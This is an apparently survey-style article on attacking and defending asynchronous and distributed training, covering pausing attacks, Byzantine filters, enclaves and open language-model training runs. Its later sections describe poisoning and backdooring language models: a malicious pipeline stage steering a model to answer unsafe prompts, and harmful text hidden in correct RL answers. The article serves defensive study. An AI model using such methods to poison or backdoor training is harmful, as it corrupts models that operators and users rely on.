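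Real networks don't fully separate the two tasks, and learning a backdoor often disturbs ordinary predictions a little. Attackers also often enlarge a backdoor update to outweigh the honest ones, which makes it easier to detect. In synchronous tests on CIFAR-10, Sageflow held the success rate of such an enlarged backdoor to about 2%. But when the attacker didn't enlarge the update, overall accuracy barely changed, and Park and colleagues found that Sageflow slowed the backdoor but couldn't stop it. Backdoors also got past trusted-gradient checks in the 2026 tests, with success rates of up to 54% against Zeno++ and 32% against AFLGuard.

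General sabotage can be disguised too, as in Pang and colleagues' attacks on checks of loss, entropy and similarity.

### The cost for large models

An ordinary parameter server only adds numbers. With Zeno++ or AFLGuard, it also has to compute gradients, so for a large model it needs hardware that can train that model. The test takes little compute by comparison, because an inner product takes one multiplication per parameter.

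Xie and colleagues calculate that their server processes 12.8 trusted images per accepted update, since it uses 128 images every ten updates. Each worker processes 128 images for every update it sends, but the updates are divided among ten workers, so each worker also averages 12.8 images per update if the server accepts everything. The server therefore does about as much computing as one worker, or half as much if it rejects half of the updates. Xie and colleagues describe the server's load as much less than a worker's, which is misleading because the workers take turns.

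Gao and colleagues timed the methods on a network with a million parameters. Ordinary asynchronous SGD took 0.04 seconds, Zeno++ 0.06 and AFLGuard 0.08. Timings on such a small network are weak evidence of how long the methods would take on a model with billions of parameters.

The amount of computing Sageflow requires grows with the number of models the server receives, because the server runs each one on all the public data. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the server ran 20 models per round on 1,000 images each, in total about eight times as many images as one worker processed in its own training. But the server only made predictions, which takes less computing than training. The server also has to see every model individually, and Park and colleagues leave open how to combine this with cryptography that hides each worker's contribution.

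Adding workers to Zeno++ requires either more computation on the server or a looser error bound. With 1,000 workers and a refresh every ten updates (k = 10), the server would need as much computing power as 100 workers if it accepted every update. Xie and colleagues suggest setting k to the number of workers, which would keep the server's load at that of one worker. But raising k from 10 to 1,000 makes the k² term in the error bound 10,000 times larger.

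## Limiting staleness, timing and write access

A training system can also restrict when and how updates reach the model, without evaluating the gradients. Limits on timing help mainly against a malicious scheduler, and limits on write access against a malicious worker. Most of these limits reduce the speed advantage of asynchronous training.

### Waiting at the end of each epoch

Two of the three pausing attacks need a thread that still has its learning rate from early in training. To prevent this in shared-memory systems, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend making all threads wait for each other at regular points, such as the end of each epoch. If the operating system pauses a thread in epoch 149, the others finish that epoch and wait for the paused thread to catch up before moving on to a lower learning rate.

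The time lost to waiting depends on how the workers divide the work. Suppose three workers need one second per gradient and a fourth needs four. In PyTorch's example, every worker goes through the whole dataset in each epoch, so the fast workers would spend three quarters of their time waiting. If the workers instead draw minibatches from a common pool until it is empty, each waits for at most one slow gradient. CIFAR-10 has 782 minibatches of 64, which these four workers can process in about four minutes, so a four-second wait is less than 2% of that time.

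With this defence, the operating system can halt training by pausing a single thread. The owner could set a time limit after which the other threads continue. But the paused thread might then resume with its old learning rate, so the program would also have to block that thread's writes.

Waiting doesn't stop the third attack, in which many threads apply small updates from skewed minibatches. That attack uses the current learning rate and can take place within a single epoch.

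### Tying each update to its epoch

Alistarh and colleagues get a similar effect without making threads wait. In their variant, the learning rate halves in stages, called epochs, and a gradient may change the model only in the epoch in which a thread computed it.

To enforce this, each thread can check the current epoch number in shared memory before writing, but the check and the write have to be one indivisible operation. Otherwise, the operating system can pause a thread between the two. The thread might check the number in epoch 149, sleep for 200 epochs and then write anyway.

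Alistarh and colleagues suggest using double-compare-single-swap, which checks two places in memory, here the epoch number and the parameter, and changes the parameter only if both hold the expected values. Common processors have no single instruction for this, so a program has to build it from simpler ones, which slows down every write.

They also suggest giving each epoch its own copy of the model. A late thread then writes to an old copy that the other threads no longer use. The program can't reuse an old copy's memory while a paused thread might still write to it, so old copies accumulate. At four bytes per parameter, nine copies of a billion-parameter model would take 36 GB.

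The program should tag each update with the epoch from which the thread took its learning rate. In the attack that steers a model towards a chosen label, the thread takes its learning rate, sleeps, and then reads the parameters and computes its gradient. If the program tags the update with the epoch of that computation, the update passes the staleness check despite its old learning rate. With the recommended tag, an update whose learning rate comes from epoch 149 can't enter the model in epoch 350.

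This check wastes only the gradients in progress when an epoch ends. With eight threads and 782 minibatches per epoch, that is at most seven gradients, or less than 1% of the epoch's gradients. Like waiting, it does not stop attacks within an epoch.

### Why a staleness limit isn't enough

Maranjyan and colleagues reject every gradient with a staleness of R or more, which needn't slow training when workers are honest. They set R to σ²/ε, rounded up, where σ² is the variance of the noise in a gradient and ε is the target for the squared length of the true gradient. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, R is 100. If the server can interrupt its workers, it can also cancel a gradient computation as soon as its staleness reaches R.

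Their learning rate is at most 1/(2RL), where L measures how fast the gradient changes. This limit prevents a burst of old gradients from overshooting. On the loss x²/2, L is 1. If R threads all read x and then apply their gradients, they subtract at most R · x/(2R) = x/2 in total, so the model moves no more than halfway to the minimum.

The pausing attacks can get around a staleness limit. A thread that sleeps before reading the parameters has a staleness of zero when it wakes, however long it slept. Reading the parameters before drawing the minibatch would help, because a thread that then slept with a skewed minibatch would become stale. But a thread that slept before both steps would still have an old learning rate and stay within the staleness limit.

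The attack with many small updates involves only short delays. If N threads read the same parameters and then write one after another, the first update has a staleness of 0 and the last has N − 1. With R = 100, 100 threads can do this without any rejections. An attacker with 300 threads could release them in three groups of 100, each of which reads the parameters just before writing. Even R = 1, which allows no staleness, wouldn't stop an attacker from applying skewed minibatches one at a time.

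Another approach is to restart a thread if the others have made more than P updates since its own last update. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that this doesn't fix an outdated learning rate. Each thread has an outer loop that counts epochs and sets the learning rate, and an inner loop that draws minibatches and updates the model. A restart sends the thread back only to the top of the inner loop, so it computes a fresh gradient but still multiplies it by the old rate of 0.1 instead of 0.001. If the thread also draws a new minibatch, the attacker loses control over the label but can still ruin the model's accuracy.

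A system can also limit staleness by making fast workers wait for slow ones, as in an earlier parameter server that Zhang and colleagues describe. Since the server never rejects a gradient, a scheduler can't bias the model by making gradients of one kind arrive too late. But the scheduler can stop training by pausing one worker.

### Keeping the learning rate on the server

Many parameter servers store the learning rate and multiply each incoming gradient by it. A worker that is paused during epoch 150 then has no old learning rate to apply when it resumes. If the operating system pauses the server instead, all training stops, so the learning rate doesn't become outdated. According to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, keeping the learning rate on the server defeats the attacks that rely on an old one.

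Applying the learning rate on the server adds one multiplication per parameter. Chiron, a system for asynchronous training inside SGX enclaves, still reduces the server's workload by leaving the learning rate to the workers, which makes it vulnerable to all three pausing attacks.

A model split across several servers may also be vulnerable. If each server keeps its own learning rate, the operating system could pause one while the others continue, then resume it with an outdated rate for its part of the model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it. Peer-to-peer systems have no central server to hold the rate.

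In lock-free memory, threads can read a shared learning rate just before they write. This leaves less time for the rate to become outdated, but the operating system can still pause a thread after it has multiplied its gradient by the old rate and before it writes the result.

### Fixing the order of updates

If timing can't affect the result, pausing threads achieves nothing except delay. Pan, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *CYCLADES*, describe a way to do this on one machine:

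1. Draw a batch of updates at random and number them in the order in which a single thread would apply them.
2. Sort them into groups, so that any two updates that use the same parameter are in the same group.
3. Give each group to one core, which applies its updates in numerical order.
4. Wait until every core has finished, then draw the next batch.

Suppose update 1 uses parameters A and B, update 2 uses C, and update 3 uses B and D. Updates 1 and 3 share B, so one core applies 1 and then 3. Another core can apply update 2 at any time, because no other update uses C. The final model is exactly what a single thread would have produced from the same random draws.

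This stops all three pausing attacks, because the operating system can no longer choose which minibatch enters the model last or which learning rate it gets. It also makes the run repeatable, so the owner can train again on another machine with the same draws and compare the results, which would reveal a thread that had written something else. The comparison requires a second training run, unless the owner saves checkpoints and repeats only a few stretches.

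Fixing the order can even save time if each update uses few parameters. On a film-rating dataset, a batch of 5,000 updates split into 1,664 groups of about three. With 18 threads, Pan and colleagues trained 9 to 10 times as fast as a single thread on this dataset and a word-modelling task, while Hogwild! was 7 to 9 times as fast. Working out the groups took as long as 4 to 14 Hogwild! passes through the data, depending on the task, but a program has to do this only once per dataset.

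The method gives little speedup when updates overlap heavily. Pan and colleagues tested it on a dataset of web addresses with 3.2 million features, a few of which appeared in almost every example. After they removed the 548 most common features, 16 threads were still hardly faster than one. The method came close to Hogwild! only after they removed 1,555. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues rule it out for neural networks because the networks' updates are dense, so they would all fall into one group and leave one core with all the work.

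A neural network's training run could still be repeatable if the workers took turns in a fixed order, but they would all then move at the pace of the slowest. The four workers above would make 60 updates a minute instead of 195.

### Putting a gatekeeper in front of the model

A malicious worker with direct write access to the parameters can ignore all of these timing rules. The owner can instead allow only one process, a gatekeeper, to write to them. Workers still read the shared parameters directly but send their updates to the gatekeeper, which can check each one before adding it to the model. This stops a worker from overwriting the model, but it requires an extra copy of every update, and updates may have to queue. For a large neural network, adding an update takes far less work than computing it, so the delay should be small unless there are many workers. Sparse models would be slowed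 more, because their updates are quick to compute.

The simplest check is a cap on length. If a gradient is longer than C, the gatekeeper shrinks it to C. Each update then moves the model by at most α · C, and k updates move it by at most:

α · k · C

The model moves this far only if all k updates point in the same direction. With α = 0.01 and C = 1, an attacker who wants to move the model by 5 needs at least 500 updates instead of one. If the gatekeeper also accepts at most ten updates a minute from each worker, sending 500 takes one worker at least 50 minutes, during which honest updates pull the model back. An attacker with 50 false identities could send them in one minute.

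Both limits also slow honest workers. On the loss x²/2 with α = 0.1, training normally takes 22 steps to bring x from 10 to 1. With C = 1, each step moves x by only 0.1, so training takes 90 steps. A rate limit holds back fast honest workers.

Small coding mistakes can make the cap fail. Any size comparison with NaN, the value for an undefined result, is false, so a rule that rejects updates longer than C lets through an update whose length is NaN. Accepting only updates whose length is at most C prevents this. The cap can also fail when the model is split across servers. If a hundred servers each cap their own slice of an update at C, the whole update can have a length of 10C. To prevent this, the servers have to add up the squared lengths of the slices before applying any of them.

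A cap limits the speed of an attack, but a patient attacker can keep pushing the parameters in the same direction. A cap also does little against a backdoor that needs only a small change to the parameters. The filters in the previous two sections are meant to catch such updates by their direction.

Capping gradients also doesn't protect against an outdated learning rate if workers multiply by the rate themselves. The gatekeeper would have to cap the whole step, α · g, and lower that cap as training progresses.

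### Logs and checkpoints

If the owner discovers an attack later, they can use a log to find which worker sent each update and when. Subtracting the malicious updates from the model can make it worse, though, because honest updates may have already corrected for them. Suppose a model with loss x²/2 is at its minimum, x = 0, when an attacker adds 10 to x. With α = 0.1, 44 honest steps bring x back to about 0.1. Subtracting the 10 would then move x to −9.9.

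The safer option is to return to a checkpoint from before the attack and train again without the malicious worker. The owner can't replay the later honest updates, because the workers computed them from a corrupted model. With a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, the owner loses up to 1,000 good updates from before the attack and every update after it.

The log can be small because the sender, time and length of each update take a few bytes and are enough to choose a checkpoint. For a model with a billion parameters, 10,000 complete updates would take 40 TB, and each checkpoint takes 4 GB.

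Rollback also works against a malicious scheduler that attacks just before training ends, provided the owner tests the final model against earlier ones. It can't help with damage that nobody notices, such as a backdoor.

### What enclaves leave to the host

Enclaves control write access more strictly than a gatekeeper, because they keep even the machine's operator away from the parameters. More recent hardware protects whole virtual machines in a similar way. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe three guarantees of AMD's version:

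- The host can't read the virtual machine's memory or registers.
- The hardware detects any attempt by the host to tamper with that memory.
- The virtual machine can prove to an outsider what code it started with.

The last guarantee also helps against malicious workers. If a parameter server accepts updates only from workers that prove they run the right code, a worker can't simply make up a gradient, although it can still train on bad data. The guarantee is weaker when contributors own their machines, because the design doesn't defend against physical attacks on the hardware. Asad and colleagues cite several recent successful attacks of this kind.

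The design also doesn't guarantee availability, because the host has to divide the processors among customers and could always switch the machine off. The host can therefore pause and resume the virtual machine. For most programs, a pause only delays the result. In asynchronous SGD, the result depends on timing, so a host that controls scheduling can influence the model.

Virtual machines make the pausing attacks harder. Under SGX, the host's operating system schedules each training thread directly. A protected virtual machine has its own operating system, which assigns threads to virtual processors. But as *Heckler* (2024) notes, the host still schedules the virtual processors under both AMD's system and Intel's equivalent, TDX. Stopping a virtual processor also stops the thread running on it, though the attacker would have to work out which thread that is and what it has drawn. The host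 also controls part of the translation of memory addresses, so it can probably still see which pages the virtual machine uses.

Nvidia has extended this protection to GPUs, starting with its Hopper generation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GPU protection works only with a protected virtual machine, and that it also covers the secrecy and integrity of data but not availability. The host can still pause the virtual processors that send work to the GPU.

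Newer SGX processors can at least notify a thread that it was interrupted. In *AEX-Notify*, Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues designed a feature that runs code the programmer chooses whenever an enclave resumes. This code could make the thread drop its minibatch and look up the current learning rate. But operating systems interrupt threads often, so restarting after every interruption would waste a lot of work.

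Reacting only to long pauses would be better, but an enclave can't easily measure them. *Triad* (2023) points out that a thread can't tell how long it was paused, and *TriHaRd* (2025) adds that the host can change the processor's clock during an interruption. For training, a count of updates kept in the enclave's own memory is more useful than a clock, because the host can't alter the count and it shows how far the model has advanced. If the host pauses every thread, the count and the model both stop changing.

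Hiding the minibatches would make it harder to steer the model towards a label. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues mention software that blocks page-watching, but warn that the host has many other ways to observe memory use. *AEX-NStep* (2025) supports this concern. Its attacks extracted cryptographic keys from an enclave by counting interrupts, even with Intel's new feature switched on. Shuffling the data itself in a way that reveals nothing would be safer, but probably very slow for large datasets. None of these defences affects the simplest attack, which needs no information about the data.

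### When the attacker controls every thread

Defences that compare workers usually assume that at most f of them are malicious, but an operating system can pause every worker thread. It can pause each thread once that thread has drawn a skewed minibatch, until all of them hold one.

Suppose the server then takes the median of eight gradients. The median stays close to normal if three threads have minibatches skewed towards label 7, but it is skewed too if all eight do. Each thread has run the correct code on real data, so the server can't solve this by identifying and removing malicious workers. A check against trusted data might catch some of these updates, but it can't prevent the operating system from choosing among those that pass.

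The table compares the defences, with pausing attacks in the first two columns and malicious workers in the next two.

| Defence | Old learning rate | Many small skewed updates | Huge or overwriting update | Flood of small updates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting after each epoch | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect | Idle threads; one paused thread halts training |
| Tying updates to epochs | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect | Slower writes or extra memory |
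| Staleness limit | No effect if the thread sleeps before reading | Limits the size of each group | No effect | No effect | Little, if R is well chosen |
| Learning rate on one server | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect | One multiplication per parameter |
| Fixed order | Stops it | Stops it | Exposes it in a repeat run | Exposes it in a repeat run | Almost no speed-up for neural networks |
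| Gatekeeper with cap and rate limit | Limits it if the cap covers the whole step | Limits the total movement | Stops it | Slows it down | Slower early training; limits on fast workers |
| Log and checkpoints | Reversible if noticed | Reversible if noticed | Reversible if noticed | Reversible if noticed | Storage and repeated training |
| Enclaves alone | No effect | No effect | Stops it if every worker must prove its code | Stops made-up updates on the same condition | Special hardware |

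## Language-model training with outside contributors

Most asynchronous training of language models happens on machines that one organisation controls, so no outsider can send a malicious update. But since 2025, at least three large training runs have accepted work from people the operator doesn't know.

Companies use asynchrony mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers to problems and learns from those that score well. Some GPUs write answers while others train on answers written earlier. In systems such as AReaL and *DORA* (2026), one operator normally runs both groups of GPUs. *Stale but Stable* (2026) calls asynchronous reinforcement learning a core technique for training large models, and *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's Llama 4 as one large run that used it. Pre-training, in which a model first learns from ordinary text, is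 mostly synchronous (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026).

The three open runs took different kinds of contribution:

- In INTELLECT-2 (2025), outsiders generated text for the reinforcement learning of a model with 32 billion parameters.
- In Covenant-72B (2026), outsiders trained copies of a 72-billion-parameter model and sent in the resulting changes.
- In Pluralis-8B (2026), which ran on the Agora system, 330 contributors' machines helped to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days.

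*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two earlier runs over the internet, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, admitted only approved participants. Covenant-72B works in synchronous rounds, but an asynchronous system could use similar checks.

### Gradients

Outsiders do not send ordinary parameter gradients to a shared server in any of these runs, partly because the gradients are so large. At two bytes per number, a gradient for Pluralis-8B would take 17 GB, and Avraham and colleagues estimate that exchanging gradients over a home connection takes tens of minutes per step. If an operator accepted such gradients without checking them, a single forged one could change the model's parameters to almost any values.

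Outside contributors to Pluralis-8B send a different kind of gradient. The system splits the model into seven stages, each a group of layers, and passes every text through one worker per stage. Each worker returns its activations, the outputs of its layers. In the backward pass, it returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations it received, which the worker in the previous stage uses to compute its own parameter gradient.

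Suppose an honest worker's stage computes y = w · x, and the next worker returns a forged gradient v for y. The honest worker then computes v · x as the gradient for w. The attacker chooses v but not x, so it can enlarge or reverse the honest worker's gradient but cannot set it exactly. Forged activations spread further because they affect the outputs and gradients of every later stage.

In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained by 128 workers. They made a quarter of the workers in each stage malicious, though only some of these attacked at the same time. The table shows the final loss with and without their defence. A loss of 3.8 means that the model typically gave the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of about 1 in 46. At 7.7, the probability was about 1 in 2,200.

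| What malicious workers sent | Activations, no defence | Activations, SENTINEL | Gradients, no defence | Gradients, SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 3.82 | 3.82 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Random values | 7.78 | 3.83 | 9.60 | 3.82 |
| Their own values from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Correct values with reversed signs | 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Noise that resembles real values | 7.68 | 3.83 | 4.18 | 3.94 |

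SENTINEL places trusted programs between the stages. Each program keeps a running average of recent activations and gradients, and flags a worker whose values are unusually far from that average by any of four measures. SENTINEL normally bans a worker after five violations. It missed every reversed gradient, but these did little damage.

False alarms can be a bigger problem for SENTINEL than missed attackers. When malicious workers replayed old activations in a 1.2-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL caught all of them, but only 37.5% of the workers it flagged were malicious. It also needs an honest majority in each stage and a start-up period with only honest workers, which lasted 1,000 steps in these tests.

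*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) considers an attacker with a subtler aim, to plant a backdoor. The attacker controls one middle stage of a trained model while a group fine-tunes it. The attacker trains a backdoored copy of the model in advance, then repeatedly pushes its own stage towards that copy during fine-tuning, so that the resulting model answers unsafe prompts. This is harder with a single stage than with access to the whole model.

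### Weight changes after many steps

Workers can communicate less often if each takes many steps on its own copy of the model and then sends the total change:

δ = x_start − x_end

The server subtracts δ from the model's parameters as if it were a gradient, usually after multiplying it by a learning rate. *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling* (Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues, 2024) tried this on workers all controlled by one operator, with up to 150 million parameters and 50 local steps.

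Asynchrony reduced quality even without an attacker. With four workers, the final perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, was 44.3, compared with 41.4 for synchronous training. Dividing the weight of each change by √(1 + τ), where τ is its staleness, helped only slightly, and also discarding changes with a staleness above 10 added little. The gap remained when all workers were equally fast. Much of it came from momentum on the server, which overshoots when the server applies several similar changes one after another instead of averaging them. Updating the momentum less often and giving slow workers fewer steps lowered perplexity to about 41.1.

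Momentum also prolongs the effect of a forged change. In the version that Liu and colleagues used, with server learning rate ε and momentum β, a change δ moves the model by ε(1 + β)δ at once, then by εβ²δ, εβ³δ and so on in later updates. The total is:

ε · δ / (1 − β)

With β = 0.9, the model moves by 1.9εδ immediately and by another 8.1εδ later. If the server banned the sender after the first bad change but kept that change in its momentum, most of the damage would still occur.

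An update from an honest contributor can combine 30 or 50 training steps, so a cap on the norm of each update has to be looser than a cap on single gradients. An attacker can therefore move the model further with each update, although it sends updates less often.

In Covenant-72B, each participant takes 30 local steps per round and sends a compressed change containing only 64 of every 4,096 values. A forged change can therefore alter at most 1.6% of the parameters in one round. The operator's validator, a program that scores contributions, uses several tests:

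- It applies a participant's change to the model and measures the loss on a small batch before and after.
- It compares the improvement on the data assigned to that participant with the improvement on other data. A change that helps more on the other data gets a negative score, which discourages participants from copying each other.
- It checks that the participant is in step with the current shared model, which leaves little room for outdated changes.

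The system also scales the accepted changes relative to their median length, so no participant can dominate the average by sending a huge one.

The first test resembles Zeno+, which its designers considered too slow for practical use. It takes less computation relative to training here because each change represents 5,760 training sequences and the validator tests only some of the participants in each round. But like other checks of loss, it can miss a backdoor that none of the test text triggers. Covenant-72B performed about as well as similar-sized models trained in data centres, but that doesn't show how well the checks would work against a determined attacker, because nobody knows how many participants tried to cheat.

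Pluralis-8B uses averaging instead. Each worker trains its own copy of one stage. Every 20 steps, workers on the same stage average 5% of their parameters, so averaging every parameter once takes 400 steps. Workers keep training during the averaging. When the average is ready, each worker subtracts its old values from the average and adds the difference to its current parameters, which preserves the steps taken in the meantime. A time limit ensures that the difference arrives less than three steps late.

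A new worker often starts with an outdated copy of the model because downloading it takes time. If the copy is more than three steps old, the worker only receives averages for 400 steps. It then processes text for another 100 steps, still without affecting the average.

The admission checks cover a contributor's hardware, connection, identity and software. The operator can bar a misbehaving worker by refusing to renew its credentials. Only the operator's machines compute the averages, and outsiders can't host the first or last stage. But the published algorithm takes a plain weighted average, based on the number of samples each worker reports. A worker that got past the software check could distort the average with extreme values, a false sample count or both. The rotation would slow the attack, since the worker would need 20 rounds to reach every parameter in its stage.

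### Generated text

In reinforcement learning, an outside worker can send text and leave the gradient to the operator. INTELLECT-2 works this way. Its workers write 16 answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, with a further adjustment for length. The trainer then calculates each answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

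Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

An attacker who sends text has less control than one who sends a gradient, because the trainer computes the gradient from the text and the attacker can choose only among gradients that some text would produce. An answer of 32,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 contains at most about 70 KB of information, while the INTELLECT-2 weights take up 62 GB. Training also makes an answer more likely only if it earns a good reward, and the trainer clips every gradient to a maximum length of 0.1.

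Outdated text is also less harmful than an outdated gradient. The slow worker from the earlier sections sent a gradient of 10 when the correct one was 0.42. If it had sent its training example instead, the server would have computed 0.42. In reinforcement learning, the gradient is also current, and only the choice of text is outdated.

Text from older versions of the model can still cause trouble, because the current model might no longer generate it. *Stale but Stable* reports that training becomes unstable at high staleness, and its method limits updates from stale text more tightly. Jaghouar and colleagues found no loss of reward in a 1.5-billion-parameter model when the text was up to four training rounds old. INTELLECT-2 itself used text that was at least two rounds old. Each round contained eight updates, so the text was at least 16 updates old. The servers kept only the last five versions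 of the model, and the system typically rejected text from older ones.

As with gradients, strict limits on staleness can bias training. In *DORA*, which limits staleness to a window of three, answers from the current model were correct 58.9% of the time and those from the previous version 55.6%. The gap disappeared when the researchers compared problems of equal difficulty. Hard problems lead to longer answers, which are more likely to finish after the model has changed, so discarding late answers would remove more of the hard problems. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) addresses this by separating the time an answer takes to write from the time it then waits for the trainer, and adjusting the penalty only for the writing time.

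### Checking who wrote the text

INTELLECT-2 checks text generated by outside contributors with a method called *TOPLOC* (2025). A worker records a short fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A trusted machine then runs the finished text through the model and compares its fingerprints with the worker's. Checking the text this way is up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the machine can process all the tokens at once.

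The fingerprint shows that the worker ran the text through the right model, but not that the model generated it. A cheater could produce the text another way and then run it through the right model. INTELLECT-2 therefore also checks whether the model would plausibly have generated those tokens. Further checks prevent workers from choosing easy problems or cutting answers short. INTELLECT-2 penalises and expels workers that fail a check.

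Rewards need checking too. Workers run the generated programs themselves, and a check ensures that the rewards they report are within the allowed range. That check alone can't detect a worker that reports a reward of 1 for a wrong answer. The false reward could make the model favour an answer it should avoid.

A malicious worker could also exploit corrections for staleness. Some systems adjust an answer's weight by dividing each token's current probability by its probability when the worker generated it. If the current probability is 0.5 and a worker falsely reports an original probability of 0.01, the ratio is 50 instead of about 1. INTELLECT-2 avoids this by computing both probabilities on the trainer, and it also caps the ratio.

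### Attacks through correct answers

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed that attacks through text can be effective despite these limits. The attacker submits correct answers that also contain harmful text. The reward depends on the final answer, but training reinforces every token, including the harmful ones.

Suppose a share q of the answers to a problem are poisoned and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Multiplying the advantage of a poisoned answer by their share gives their combined effect:

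√(q(1 − q))

The effect of poisoned answers is largest when they make up half of all answers to a problem (q = 0.5), where it equals 0.5. Poisoning a quarter of the answers gives 0.43, or 87% of the maximum. An attacker who supplies all the answers can reach the maximum by poisoning half of them and filling the rest with gibberish. The effect weakens as honest models improve, because their correct answers raise the average reward.

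In the main tests, one of four participants was malicious and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. Blagoev and colleagues also tried two defences. The first rejects an answer if any token is outside the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. The second uses a larger model to judge each answer.

| Attack | Effect on honest models | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a meaningless phrase | Almost 100% of answers within 40 rounds | Stops it | Stops it |
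| Teach that 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% success | Fails | Stops it after about 50 rounds |
| Import the attacker's code library | Over 50% of answers | Stops it | Stops it |
| Make answers needlessly long | Length more than doubles | Fails | Fails |

The last attack is hard to filter because the model did write the text. The attacker generates 80 answers to a problem and submits the longest of those with the highest reward. INTELLECT-2 might resist this better, since its reward falls by 0.6 for an answer 2,000 tokens over the target length. The judge accepted fewer than 4% of the answers with a planted phrase, but it also rejected about a quarter of good honest ones.

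If all participants have the same model, a stronger defence is to fix the random seed and make the computation exactly repeatable. A validator could then regenerate a submitted answer and reject it if the two differ. Blagoev and colleagues suggested this but didn't implement it.

### Whether these attacks need staleness

Apparently, no published attack on language-model training at this scale has been shown to depend on staleness. In Blagoev and colleagues' experiments, the participants exchange their answers at the same time and make one update per exchange, so the attacks work without staleness. The backdoor attack on a middle stage relies on control of that stage.

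The replay attack in the SENTINEL tests comes closest to testing the effect of an outdated model. It raised the loss to 7.68 with old activations and 10.16 with old gradients, but random values did similar damage. Activations replayed from 100 steps ago also come from both an older model and different text. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to process the current text with parameters from 100 steps ago. If the loss then stayed near 3.8, the age of the model would have had little to do with the damage.

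An attacker could more plausibly exploit staleness in systems that average weights. Avraham and colleagues make newcomers catch up because outdated weights would pull the average back towards an earlier state. A malicious worker could deliberately present an old checkpoint as current. If its contribution made up 5% of the average, it would move the affected parameters 5% of the way back towards the old checkpoint in each round. Invented weights could do far more damage, but real old weights might be harder to recognise as an attack.
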